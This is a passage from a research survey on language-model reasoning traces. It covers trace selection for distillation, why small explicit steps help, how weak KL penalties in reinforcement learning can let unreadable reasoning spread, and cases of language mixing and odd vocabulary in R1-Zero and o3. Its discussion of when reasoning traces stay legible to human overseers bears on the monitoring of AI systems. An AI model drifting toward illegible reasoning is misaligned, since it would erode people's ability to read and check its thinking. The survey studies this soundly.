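Trace length is another possible explanation. The three teachers with the shortest traces have the three highest ratios for Qwen-2.5-7B, and they also gave this student its three worst results. Without these teachers, the rank correlation with accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is still about 0.80 for the ratio but only 0.12 for surprisal. These figures are rough because they come from only eight teachers, but they suggest that the ratio reflects more than trace length, while surprisal may reflect little else.

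The ratio also seems to depend less on the individual student than the theory implies. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen-3-14B to compute it for all five students, the average correlation fell only to 0.79. The ratio may therefore largely measure a property of the traces that affects many models similarly.

In a more direct test, the researchers used the measures to choose training data, picking one of the 33 available traces for each of the 5,000 problems. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 45.7% with random choices, 46.4% with the lowest-surprisal (most familiar) traces, and 53.2% with the lowest-ratio traces. For all five students, selecting by the ratio beat every other method tried. Selecting by lowest surprisal left Qwen-3-4B slightly worse off than random choice did.

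Yang and colleagues also trained the students on 55,000 unselected traces, 5,000 from each teacher, which gives a rough idea of how many examples good selection can save. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.2%, only one point higher than with the 5,000 selected traces, and Qwen-3-14B fell from 78.6% to 72.7%. But Llama-3.1-8B rose from 28.5% to 41.5%. The researchers think Llama needed more data because it had been trained on less reasoning before.

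### Later tests and conflicting results

Two follow-ups from May 2026 used the ratio as one of their baselines, and neither found it as strong as the original experiments suggest. *LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reused the traces that Yang and colleagues had released and chose one per problem. The table shows average scores on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. A question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

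| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Lowest ratio | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48.4% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.0% | 13.2% | 22.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 32.8% | 31.6% | 32.4% | 41.1% |

Every student model did worse with the most familiar traces than with random ones. The ratio was the best of the older methods for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it made no real difference for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The reported spread comes from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so gaps of two or three points are not reliable.

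LARK, the researchers' own method, aims to choose traces on which the student's loss will fall quickly. If L is the loss and ∇L its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push on the weights, then under idealised continuous training

L(T) = L(0) × exp(−∫ρ dt), with ρ = ‖∇L‖² / L.

The starting loss L(0) and the rate of learning ρ are separate quantities. Suppose one set of traces starts at a loss of 0.6 and has a constant rate of 0.1, and another starts at 1.2 with a rate of 0.5. After two units of training, the first has fallen to 0.49 and the second to 0.44. Yu and colleagues found in practice that some selections with a lower starting loss improved more slowly than LARK's. In the traces that LARK ranked highest, the student gave the teacher's tokens an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 across all candidates. The probability it gave to other tokens was also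 concentrated on fewer alternatives, which made the correction clearer. A falling loss only shows that the student is getting better at imitating the traces, so the accuracy figures are still necessary.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers similar evidence from a different kind of training, in which the student writes the trace and the teacher gives feedback on its tokens. The feedback tended to be useful where the teacher and student disagreed.

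The studies' disagreement about which teachers work best is harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on each teacher's traces separately and tested it on AMC competition problems. Students of the two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored above 65%, while students of Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super scored below 55%. In Yang and colleagues' study, the same student did worst with the first three of these teachers. The scoring may account for part of the difference, since getting at least one of five attempts right is easier than being right on average. The training also differed, with five passes over the data at a lower learning rate instead of ten. If such choices can reverse the order of the teachers, a trace's usefulness depends on how the student is trained and tested, as well as on the trace and the student.

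Hu and colleagues report the weakest results for the ratio. They used 30 teachers, accepted only answers they had verified as correct, and limited those answers to 4,096 tokens. Their students had already gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.9% over six benchmarks when they used the ratio to choose the teacher, and 41.9% when they used it to choose each answer separately. It averaged 56.8% with an older method based on gradients and 60.3% with their own method.

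Their method favours answers that would require only small changes to the student, and its score falls as the answer's mean surprisal falls. It therefore tends to favour familiar text, the opposite of what LARK selected. On the mathematical datasets, the ratio ranked answers in roughly the reverse order of the gradient-based ideal, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.84.

The students' starting points may explain the conflict. A base model has a lot to learn from long traces, whereas an instruction-tuned model can already solve many of the problems and may lose some of that ability when trained to imitate unfamiliar text. For example, in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 31.8% to 25.5% after fine-tuning on the dataset's reference solutions. This explanation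 remains a guess because nobody has yet compared base and instruction-tuned versions of the same student under otherwise equal conditions.

Liu and colleagues also trained the student on traces that DeepSeek-R1 began and the student finished. They used a binary search to find the shortest opening of each DeepSeek-R1 trace that the student judged sufficient to solve the problem. The student then wrote the rest, and the researchers kept the combined trace if the answer was correct. Training on these traces raised accuracy to 39.6%, compared with 36.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1 traces. This fits the idea that a trace should add something new in a form close to the student's own writing. But the combined traces were also filtered for correct answers and left out the later part of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and either difference could account for some of the gain.

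### Familiarity and readability

None of this shows that readable traces are easier for models, because people did not rate the traces in the 55 pairings. The closest substitute was a score from another model, Qwen-3-32B, that combined accuracy, rigour, completeness, efficiency and presentation. That score correlated with the students' results at 0.52 on average, but it does not isolate how easy the text was to follow. All eleven teachers were models, so the experiment also does not show how human-written traces would compare.

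Two fragments quoted by Yang and colleagues show why familiarity to a model is a poor measure of readability. GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?", and the student gave several of these words ranks in the hundreds or thousands. The sentence is clipped, but someone who knows vectors can make sense of it. Nemotron-Super wrote "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", and nearly every word was the student's first choice. Most people would find the second fragment easier to read, yet Nemotron-Super's traces were not the best training material, despite their familiarity. A trace can also be familiar to a model without being useful to a reader. If it repeats one sentence fifty times, it soon becomes highly predictable to the model but explains nothing to the reader after the first time.

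Research on reading gives another reason for caution. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) compared the surprisal of words under twelve language models with the time people spent reading those words. After a simpler statistical model had accounted for the words' surface features, the strongest correlation between surprisal and the remaining differences in reading time was about 0.24. Reading time is also only a rough sign of difficulty, since a person can read quickly through a trace made of ordinary words and still fail to follow the argument.

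## Why small explicit steps can help both people and models

Few people know 6 × 47 by heart, but many can work out 6 × 40 = 240 and 6 × 7 = 42 and add the results to get 282. Each step uses something they already know. If language models benefit from small steps for the same reason, the steps that suit people may suit models too. This is probably the strongest argument for the claim, because it depends on the structure of problems and doesn't require models to resemble people. Two studies from 2023 made the argument precise, one for knowledge scattered across many documents and one for arithmetic.

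### Chaining facts that appear together

A document usually covers a few closely related subjects. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but pages on countries typically don't mention the capital's climate. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue in *Why think step by step?* that a model trained on such pages may struggle to say directly what the climate of France's capital is. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can rely on two connections that were common in its training text. They use the term "locality" for data in which things that strongly influence each other appear together and more distant things rarely do.

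A made-up example with three variables shows what a model can gain. Rain in the mountains makes a river rise, and a high river stops the ferry. It rains on half of all days. The river is high on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, and the ferry stops on 80% of days with a high river and 20% of days with a low one. The local newspaper reports on rain together with the river, and on the river together with the ferry, but never on rain together with the ferry. Because rain affects the ferry only through the river, the chance that the ferry stops on a rainy day is

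P(stop | rain) = P(stop | high) × P(high | rain) + P(stop | low) × P(low | rain) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A model trained on this newspaper has no data on rain and the ferry together, so its direct guess would probably be 50%, the overall rate at which the ferry stops. The chain gives a better estimate even if the model knows each link imperfectly. If each estimate were shifted a tenth of the way toward 50%, the result would be about 69% instead of 74%. In a written trace, the model would first state whether the river is high and then estimate the chance that the ferry stops. A single trace therefore gives 80% or 20%, and only the average over many traces approaches 74%.

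Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining gives less biased estimates in a simplified case, where the variables form a chain and the model trains only on neighbouring pairs. They also tested the idea on ten artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. For each network, they trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) on a million samples, written as lines such as "X42=1". Each sample included only a neighbourhood of linked variables, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared together.

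The models did much better on these pairs when they wrote down intermediate variables first. Variables they chose themselves worked about as well as the ideal ones. With steps, a model came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model that answered without steps needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, even though it saw all the variables together, including these pairs.

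The advantage disappeared when two variables had often appeared together in training, because the direct guess was already almost perfect. Steps also made little difference when each training sample included nearly every variable in the network. When the researchers grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models never learned reliable links to chain, and their estimates stayed close to the overall averages. Writing down irrelevant variables didn't help either.

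The steps in this experiment were lines like "X42=1", so their benefit didn't come from natural language. In real text, however, human writers decide which facts appear side by side. The links a model knows best should therefore often be ones that people have already made, and a reader could probably follow many of them. That would connect locality to readability, but the experiment can't confirm it because its data were artificial.

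### Adding from the right

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studied addition with a 10.6-million-parameter model trained on no other text. Differences between formats therefore couldn't come from habits learned from human writing.

To write the answer to 358 + 467 from left to right, a model has to begin with the 8 in 825. The hundreds digits add up to only 7, so the model must already account for the carry from the tens. In this sum the tens carry whatever the units are, because 5 + 6 is 11. In other sums the carry depends on the units: 358 + 441 is 799, but 358 + 447 is 805. A rule that always gets the first digit right must therefore take all six digits into account.

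Working from the right is simpler. First, 8 + 7 = 15, which gives a 5 and a carry of 1. Then 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, which gives a 2 and a carry of 1. Finally, 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Each output digit depends on only two digits and a carry. A model that writes the answer in this order produces "528". The carry doesn't appear in the output, but the model can recover it from the previous column, since adding 8 and 7 can only give a 5 if there is a carry.

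Lee and colleagues compared both orders with two formats that show the steps first and then the answer in its usual order. The last column is the number of examples times their length.

| Format | Output for 358 + 467 | Tokens per example | Examples needed | Total training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 825 | 13 | Stalls at 85–87% accuracy with 10,000 | 130,000 |
| Reversed | 528 | 15 | About 2,500 to over 4,000, depending on the experiment | About 38,000 to over 60,000 |
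| Short steps | Each digit and carry, then 825 | 64 | 2,000 | 128,000 |
| Detailed steps | Each column's sum in full, then 825 | 281 | 1,000 | 281,000 |

This is a direct test of version (b) of the claim, that models learn readable traces from fewer examples. The detailed steps, which a patient reader can follow, needed the fewest examples by far. They also needed the most text, and the reversed format was the cheapest in tokens. (With enough examples, the model even learned to add when the digits and carries in its short steps were random.)

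The reversed format follows the order of pencil arithmetic, but its output is harder to read. Someone adding on paper also starts from the right, but can write each digit to the left of the last one, so the answer still reads 825. A language model can only write at the end of its text, so to calculate in the same order it has to write the number backwards, as 528.

Subtraction is a similar example. To work out 128 − 367, most people notice that 367 is larger, calculate 367 − 128 = 239 and add a minus sign. Lee and colleagues compared this method with a less familiar one that goes column by column, lets the last column become negative, and finishes with −300 + 61 = −239. The familiar method worked much worse, mostly because of errors in judging which number was larger. That comparison can involve every digit, whereas each column needs only two digits and a borrow.

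Steps can also fail because they are no easier than the original problem. To compute sine in steps, the researchers used a series that requires repeated exponentiation. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 examples and counted answers as correct if they were within 0.005 of the true value. Adding steps lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 72.8% for the largest version, Davinci, from 80.8% to 15% for Curie, and from 67.8% to 25.2% for the smallest, Ada.

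When Davinci was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, reversing the output raised its accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8% to 66.0%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model first had to unlearn the usual order from pretraining. With detailed steps, it reached 99.5% on both tasks.

*Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) searches automatically for generation orders that models learn easily. Its method rediscovered reversed output for arithmetic, and on some other tasks it found orders that models learned better than the best hand-designed one. The easiest order for a model may therefore be one that people wouldn't think of.

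### Which steps a model can learn

Theorists often study parity, a problem in which the final answer gives a learner almost no useful information. The input is a list of random bits, and the question is whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit in the subset reverses the answer, so a learner that has identified all but one of the relevant bits can still do no better than chance. A trace can split the problem into steps by giving the parity of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of those results, and so on. Eight relevant bits take three rounds, and each step combines only two values.

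Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, note that written steps reduce the number of examples needed for such a task from exponential to polynomial in the input length. They also prove that a model can learn parity just as efficiently with a staged curriculum that moves the steps into its internal layers, after which it can answer without writing them down. Explicit steps can therefore be very useful during training without being necessary later, which is evidence against version (d), at least for this problem.

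It also helps if every step uses the same rule, as every column does in addition. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case the number of examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the chain. Lee and colleagues' addition experiments fit this result. As the numbers went from 3 digits to 10, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the other formats needed about as many as before.

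Written steps also extend what a model can compute. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) summarises proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve some inherently serial problems only if it writes intermediate steps. One such problem is applying a long series of reorderings to a list, each to the result of the one before. In these proofs, the steps must carry the right information but need not be readable.

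Sometimes a model finds suitable steps without examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a very simple transformer that has to follow connections through a graph and is rewarded only for the correct final answer. Training leads it to move through the graph one point at a time, which a person can follow. It learns this procedure only if the training data include enough short, easy cases, because otherwise it gets too little useful feedback.

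### When more steps hurt

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) explain in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* why making steps smaller should help only up to a point. They treat each step as a choice among m options and estimate that the chance of error is proportional to m^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. A model that chooses among N answers at once therefore has an error proportional to N^(2/d). If it instead reaches the answer through n choices of m options each, so that mⁿ = N, the total error is at most n × m^(2/d) on the same scale.

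For example, with d = 4 and 4,096 possible answers, the formula gives these relative errors:

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

Splitting the problem in two removes most of the error. Beyond four steps, each additional step makes the choices only slightly easier and adds another chance to go wrong. The optimum is e^(d/2) options per step, or about 7.4 here. The argument assumes that the model can already identify plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it fits mathematics better than creative writing.

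Nadgir and colleagues found part of the expected pattern in Qwen3-32B, which was about ten times less uncertain about the next token in human-written solutions to school mathematics problems than in Wikipedia articles. When it had to answer the problems immediately, it was about as uncertain as with Wikipedia. In small transformers trained on artificial logic problems, extra steps increased errors when each step had few options and reduced them when each step had many.

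The evidence from larger models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary the length of traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3. Errors were generally lowest at intermediate lengths, but there was no clear optimum for the hardest competition problems, and the researchers concede that the results don't prove that an optimal length exists. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports a "critical length" at which accuracy peaks, across ten tasks and a range of models. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), accuracy on two sets of easy mathematics problems peaked at two or three steps, about as many as the problems require.

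Longer traces don't necessarily contain smaller steps, though. They may include repetition or abandoned attempts, and a model may write more because the problem is hard for it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that incorrect answers often come with longer traces than correct ones. Shortening a trace for the same problem would better test whether the extra text does any harm.

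More training on steps can also make a model temporarily worse. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that learns to fit a linear formula to data points. The model trained on short series of estimates, each slightly better than the last, and then had to continue for more steps than it had ever seen. With enough training, it learned the exact rule and could keep going. But when each problem contained few data points, adding more training steps at first increased the errors in long runs and only later made those runs stable.

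The study distinguishes errors that add up from errors that multiply. If a model adds an error of 1 at each step, it is off by 10 after ten steps. If an initial error of 1 grows by half at each step, it reaches about 58 after ten steps. A partly learned rule can therefore look good over two or three steps and fail badly over twenty. These traces were numerical estimates, not words, so the result concerns how stable the rule is, not how clearly it is explained.

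### What people and models have in common here

*Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steps help people and models for the same reasons. Earlier studies had found that both do better on analogies within one field ("nose is to smell as tongue is to taste") than on analogies between fields ("nose is to smell as antenna is to signal"). Locality could explain this difference, since words from different fields rarely appear together.

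The researchers trained small transformers on artificial analogies and made analogies between two groups of symbols extremely rare in the training data. The models solved these rare analogies poorly when they answered directly, but well when they first wrote down the relation between the first two symbols. Results were less consistent for five Llama language models on 60 real analogies. Prompting for steps tended to help with analogies between fields, but it made one model worse at them.

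Russin and colleagues also considered whether steps help by reducing interference between similar things. In two experiments, eighty people solved puzzles that mixed two analogies, and they were slower and less accurate when misleading pairs of words had similar meanings. Letting some participants highlight or display one possible pairing at a time slowed them down without making them more accurate overall. Those who spent more time looking at the correct pairing did better, but they may have looked at it longer because they had already recognised it. The better language models also did worse on puzzles with misleading pairs. In preliminary tests, asking models to write out every possible pairing first made them significantly worse.

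Even where the same steps help people and models, the two may learn them differently. Lee and colleagues trained a model to add one-digit and three-digit numbers, and it could not add two-digit numbers. Another model learned the detailed steps for adding numbers of up to three digits, but when given four-digit numbers, it dropped a digit from each and continued as if they had three. Someone who understands column addition would add another column. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers learned the digits of a sum from the most significant to the least, the reverse of the order in which people calculate them.

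Adding from the right is easier for anything that has to produce the digits one at a time, because carries move to the left. A mechanical calculator also passes its carries from right to left, but it does so because of how addition works, so this isn't evidence that it thinks like a person.

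## Why models begin with readable reasoning, and whether reinforcement learning keeps it

Another explanation for readable traces depends on how developers train models, not on the structure of problems. It has three premises:

- Pretraining makes human-like text probable, so a model's first traces resemble human writing.
- Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model already produces.
- Departures from ordinary language earn too little extra reward to take over.

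If all three premises hold, traces start out readable and stay that way, even if human and machine reasoning have nothing else in common. Few people dispute the premise about pretraining. The other two are harder to defend, because reinforcement learning can run for thousands of steps and usually rewards only the answer.

### What the natural-language prior covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two criteria for when the natural-language prior makes text interpretable. First, developers trained the model directly to produce text that imitates human writing or looks good to people. Second, any further training incentives are weak, and ideally absent. An incentive that pushes against human language is worse than one that is unrelated to it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes both criteria in a proposal for measuring how much reasoning a model can do between written words.

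A base model meets both criteria. It may stop meeting the second after reinforcement learning on outcomes, which adds a reward that doesn't depend on wording. A length penalty, which lowers the reward for long traces, probably harms readability more because full sentences use extra tokens.

Redwood Research uses a looser standard for its own measure. The model must start from pretraining, use tokens whose meanings come from pretraining, and not have been modified to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. The standard allows any amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the traces illegible in practice, and it allows distillation from a model whose traces are already garbled. Starting from human language does not guarantee readability, which also depends on what later training rewards.

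### Why leaving ordinary language might not pay

*13 arguments about a transition to neuralese ais* gives two reasons why a model might gain little by no longer reasoning in words. The first is that retraining it to reason in another medium could take more computation than the new medium saves. The second is that the model still has to produce essays, emails and code that people can use. If its internal concepts were far from human language, it would have to translate them for every answer, and if they were close, reasoning in another medium would bring less benefit.

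These arguments compare written words with latent reasoning. They don't rule out the words themselves gradually becoming stranger, which can happen without a new medium or expensive retraining. The essay explicitly excludes such drift from its definition of neuralese.

A model under pressure to be brief could also become much more concise while remaining readable, at least to someone who knows the subject. A tightly written essay contains far more information per sentence than a typical reasoning trace, and people who need more precision usually add notation to their language, as they did for calculus, rather than invent a new one. But training may still produce unreadable improvements before readable ones.

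### How strongly a penalty holds a model in place

Developers can also keep a model close to its starting point directly. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was when training began. Let π₀(r | x) be the reference model's probability of writing trace r for question x, π(r | x) the new probability, and R(r) the trace's expected reward. Training then tries to maximise

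average of R(r) − β × average of log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)],

where both averages are over traces from the new model. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one trace to another can't improve the total. This requires R(r) − β log[π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)] to be the same for every trace. Solving for the new probability gives

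π(r | x) = π₀(r | x) × exp(R(r) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose 1% of a model's traces are unreadable, and these earn an average reward of 0.75 while readable traces earn 0.70. The ratio of unreadable to readable traces starts at 1 to 99, and the optimum multiplies it by exp(0.05 / β).

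| β | The ratio grows by a factor of | Unreadable share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.001 | about 5 × 10²¹ | nearly 100% |

A small advantage that is almost irrelevant under a strong penalty is decisive under a weak one. The premise that departures bring too little gain is therefore incomplete without the strength of the penalty.

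The example assumes that every unreadable trace has an expected reward of 0.75 and every readable one has 0.70, which would fit a style that helps a little on every problem. Suppose instead that 75% of unreadable traces and 70% of readable ones are certain to succeed, and the rest are certain to fail. At the optimum, successful traces of both kinds become more likely, and the unreadable share rises only to about 1.07%, whether β is 0.1 or 0.01. How far an unreadable style spreads therefore depends partly on whether the model can instead learn to produce the readable traces that succeed.

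Many training runs use a weak penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained without expert traces. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. After each replacement, the penalty is measured from the newer version, so the model can move further from where it started. If training reached the optimum between replacements, ten rounds at a β of 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at 0.01, and the unreadable share in the example would reach 60%.

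Real training stops well short of the optimum, in part because the model learns only from traces it samples. R1-Zero produced 512 outputs per step. A style with a probability of 1% would appear about five times in every step, giving the model plenty of examples to learn from, while one with a probability of one in a million would appear about five times in the whole run. A complete private language is therefore very unlikely to appear suddenly. The style can still change gradually, because every update alters what the model samples next.

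### What happened to R1-Zero

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek says the model's traces were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. It links the mixing to the base model, whose pretraining data were mostly in those two languages.

Much of what the training reinforced was still ordinary language. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, DeepSeek counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait". Their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a rare habit common,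 in this case one that English readers already know.

DeepSeek's explanation of why the method worked also fits the premise that training selects from what the model can already produce. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which DeepSeek believes let the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero did not start from purely human writing.

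DeepSeek trained its released model, R1, on examples chosen and edited for readability, rather than relying on pretraining to keep the traces readable. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's traces, kept those with correct answers and a readable format, and filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote others in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on these examples before starting reinforcement learning again. Later it assembled about 600,000 more reasoning examples, removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read".

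The style of R1's traces is partly a product decision. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek believed users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

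### The language-consistency reward and its cost

During R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language:

language reward = number of words in the target language / total number of words.

If a trace for an English question has 180 English words and 20 Chinese ones, this reward is 0.9. A correct answer earns another 1, so with a correct answer this trace would score 1.9 and an all-English trace would score 2, before any reward for format. The language reward measures only which language the words belong to, so a trace of English words in a meaningless order would also earn the full 1.

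To measure how the language consistency reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. DeepSeek shows only one training curve for each condition, so some of the small gap in coding could be due to chance. The model had also learned from DeepSeek's rewritten traces before this experiment, so the results don't show how the reward would have affected R1-Zero's performance.

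The scores of the full-sized models at successive stages give a less controlled comparison:

| Test | R1-Zero | After fine-tuning on rewritten traces | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
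| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Mathematics scores fell sharply after fine-tuning on readable traces, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. The final R1 is slightly better than R1-Zero on the AIME and much better at programming, but remains worse on the Chinese olympiad and on graduate-level science. These differences don't isolate the effect of readability, because the two models also trained on different data for different purposes. But the results show that a model with much tidier traces can match R1-Zero on some hard problems.

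### Forcing a bilingual model to use one language

If mixing languages helps a model reason, preventing it should reduce accuracy. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese, about seven times per problem on average. It did so in only 0.6% of its answers when the same problems were in English.

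Most of the switches were easy to understand for someone who knows both languages. In the middle of a Chinese sentence, the model might write "undefined", "Cauchy" or "polynomial long division". Li and colleagues point out that "undefined" is a single token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. At other times the model changed language completely after getting stuck, but often still failed to solve the problem.

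Li and colleagues then blocked all English words by setting their probability to zero, but left mathematical notation alone. Accuracy on the Chinese versions fell by 5.6 percentage points. But blocking English improved accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. The researchers think the model reasoned better about these problems in Chinese but still tended to switch to English.

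Li and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether a switch would help. Using it to permit, block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the exam problems. The standard deviations over five random splits of the data were 1.0 and 2.1, so the gains are modest and uncertain. As they acknowledge, blocking words may itself do harm, because it forces the model to continue with text it would not otherwise have generated.

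A different experiment suggests that access to a language the model is strong in matters more than mixing languages. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) restricted three distilled versions of R1 to particular scripts while they solved logic puzzles. On questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, the models did best when restricted to Latin or Chinese characters and worst when restricted to the script of the question. Restricting Hindi questions to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. For English, French and Chinese questions, the native script worked about as well as no restriction.

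Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one, which suggests that combining the two scripts doesn't itself help. The experiment restricted only scripts, though, so it can't rule out a benefit from mixing languages that share one, such as English, French and Spanish.

### Training towards the strongest language

The same preference can grow during reinforcement learning. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training a small Llama model on primary-school mathematics problems in Ukrainian, with rewards for correct answers. On the test problems, the share of words in the traces that were Ukrainian fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and the English share rose from 16% to 97%. Accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9%. Most of the switch happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose sharply.

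This is close to what the penalty formula describes. English traces were already fairly common at the start and succeeded more often, so training reinforced them. With a language-consistency reward, the model kept writing in Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved somewhat less.

The outcome also depended on the model and the difficulty of the problems. The same Llama model kept 94% of its words in Chinese when it trained on Chinese problems. A small Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems also kept 94% of its words in Korean. When harder problems were added to its training data, that share fell to 14.5% as the model switched to English, and its accuracy on a harder test rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The switch may not explain the whole gain, because the extra problems could have improved accuracy in any language.

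*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on German problems carried their skills over to other languages better when they were free to switch languages. Rewards for language consistency kept up to 99.9% of the output in the required language but lowered performance.

These results support the natural-language prior more than they undermine it, because the models moved towards the human languages that dominated their pretraining. This shift makes the trace easier for an English speaker to read, but a Ukrainian pupil who knows no English can no longer read it. The traces that are easiest for a model to produce may therefore be unreadable to the person who asked the question.

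It is less clear whether reinforcement learning usually increases language mixing. In Li and colleagues' tests with Chinese problems, Qwen's base model mixed languages in 14.8% of answers, its instruction-tuned version in 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview in 77.4%. In a smaller model, mixing increased during reinforcement learning, and mixed answers tended to be better than single-language answers to the same question. But R1-Zero mixed languages in only 10.9% of its answers, while R1, which DeepSeek had trained to use one language consistently, did so in 27.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that these results may differ from DeepSeek's account because their method always chose the most probable token.

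### The dispute over o3's vocabulary

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, are harder to read than a mixture of English and Chinese, which a bilingual reader can follow. They use English words in places where the words seem to make no sense. Published excerpts include "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Words such as "marinade" and "parted" also appear in unexpected contexts, and "overshadow" appears up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words are more common on graduate-level science questions than in tests of the model's honesty, so they are not just a reaction to unusual test scenarios. In 2026, researchers and independent writers debated three explanations.

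One explanation is that most of what looks like a private language in reasoning traces is shorthand that models have copied from people. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. When it works on a long logic puzzle, it abbreviates names and gradually drops verbs and spaces. The abbreviations often save no tokens, so they don't seem to be the start of a more efficient code, even though DeepSeek penalised long traces when it trained the model. "Dog" is one token, for example, while the model's abbreviation "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and would have taken 89 with the full names.

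Such abbreviations make sense in handwritten notes, where a shorter word is quicker to write. Some of the model's occasional Chinese also contains a mistake that people make when they type quickly. It writes 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"), replacing the last character with one pronounced the same way. This mistake is easy to make because many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound and choosing a character from a list. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably picked up the error from human text.

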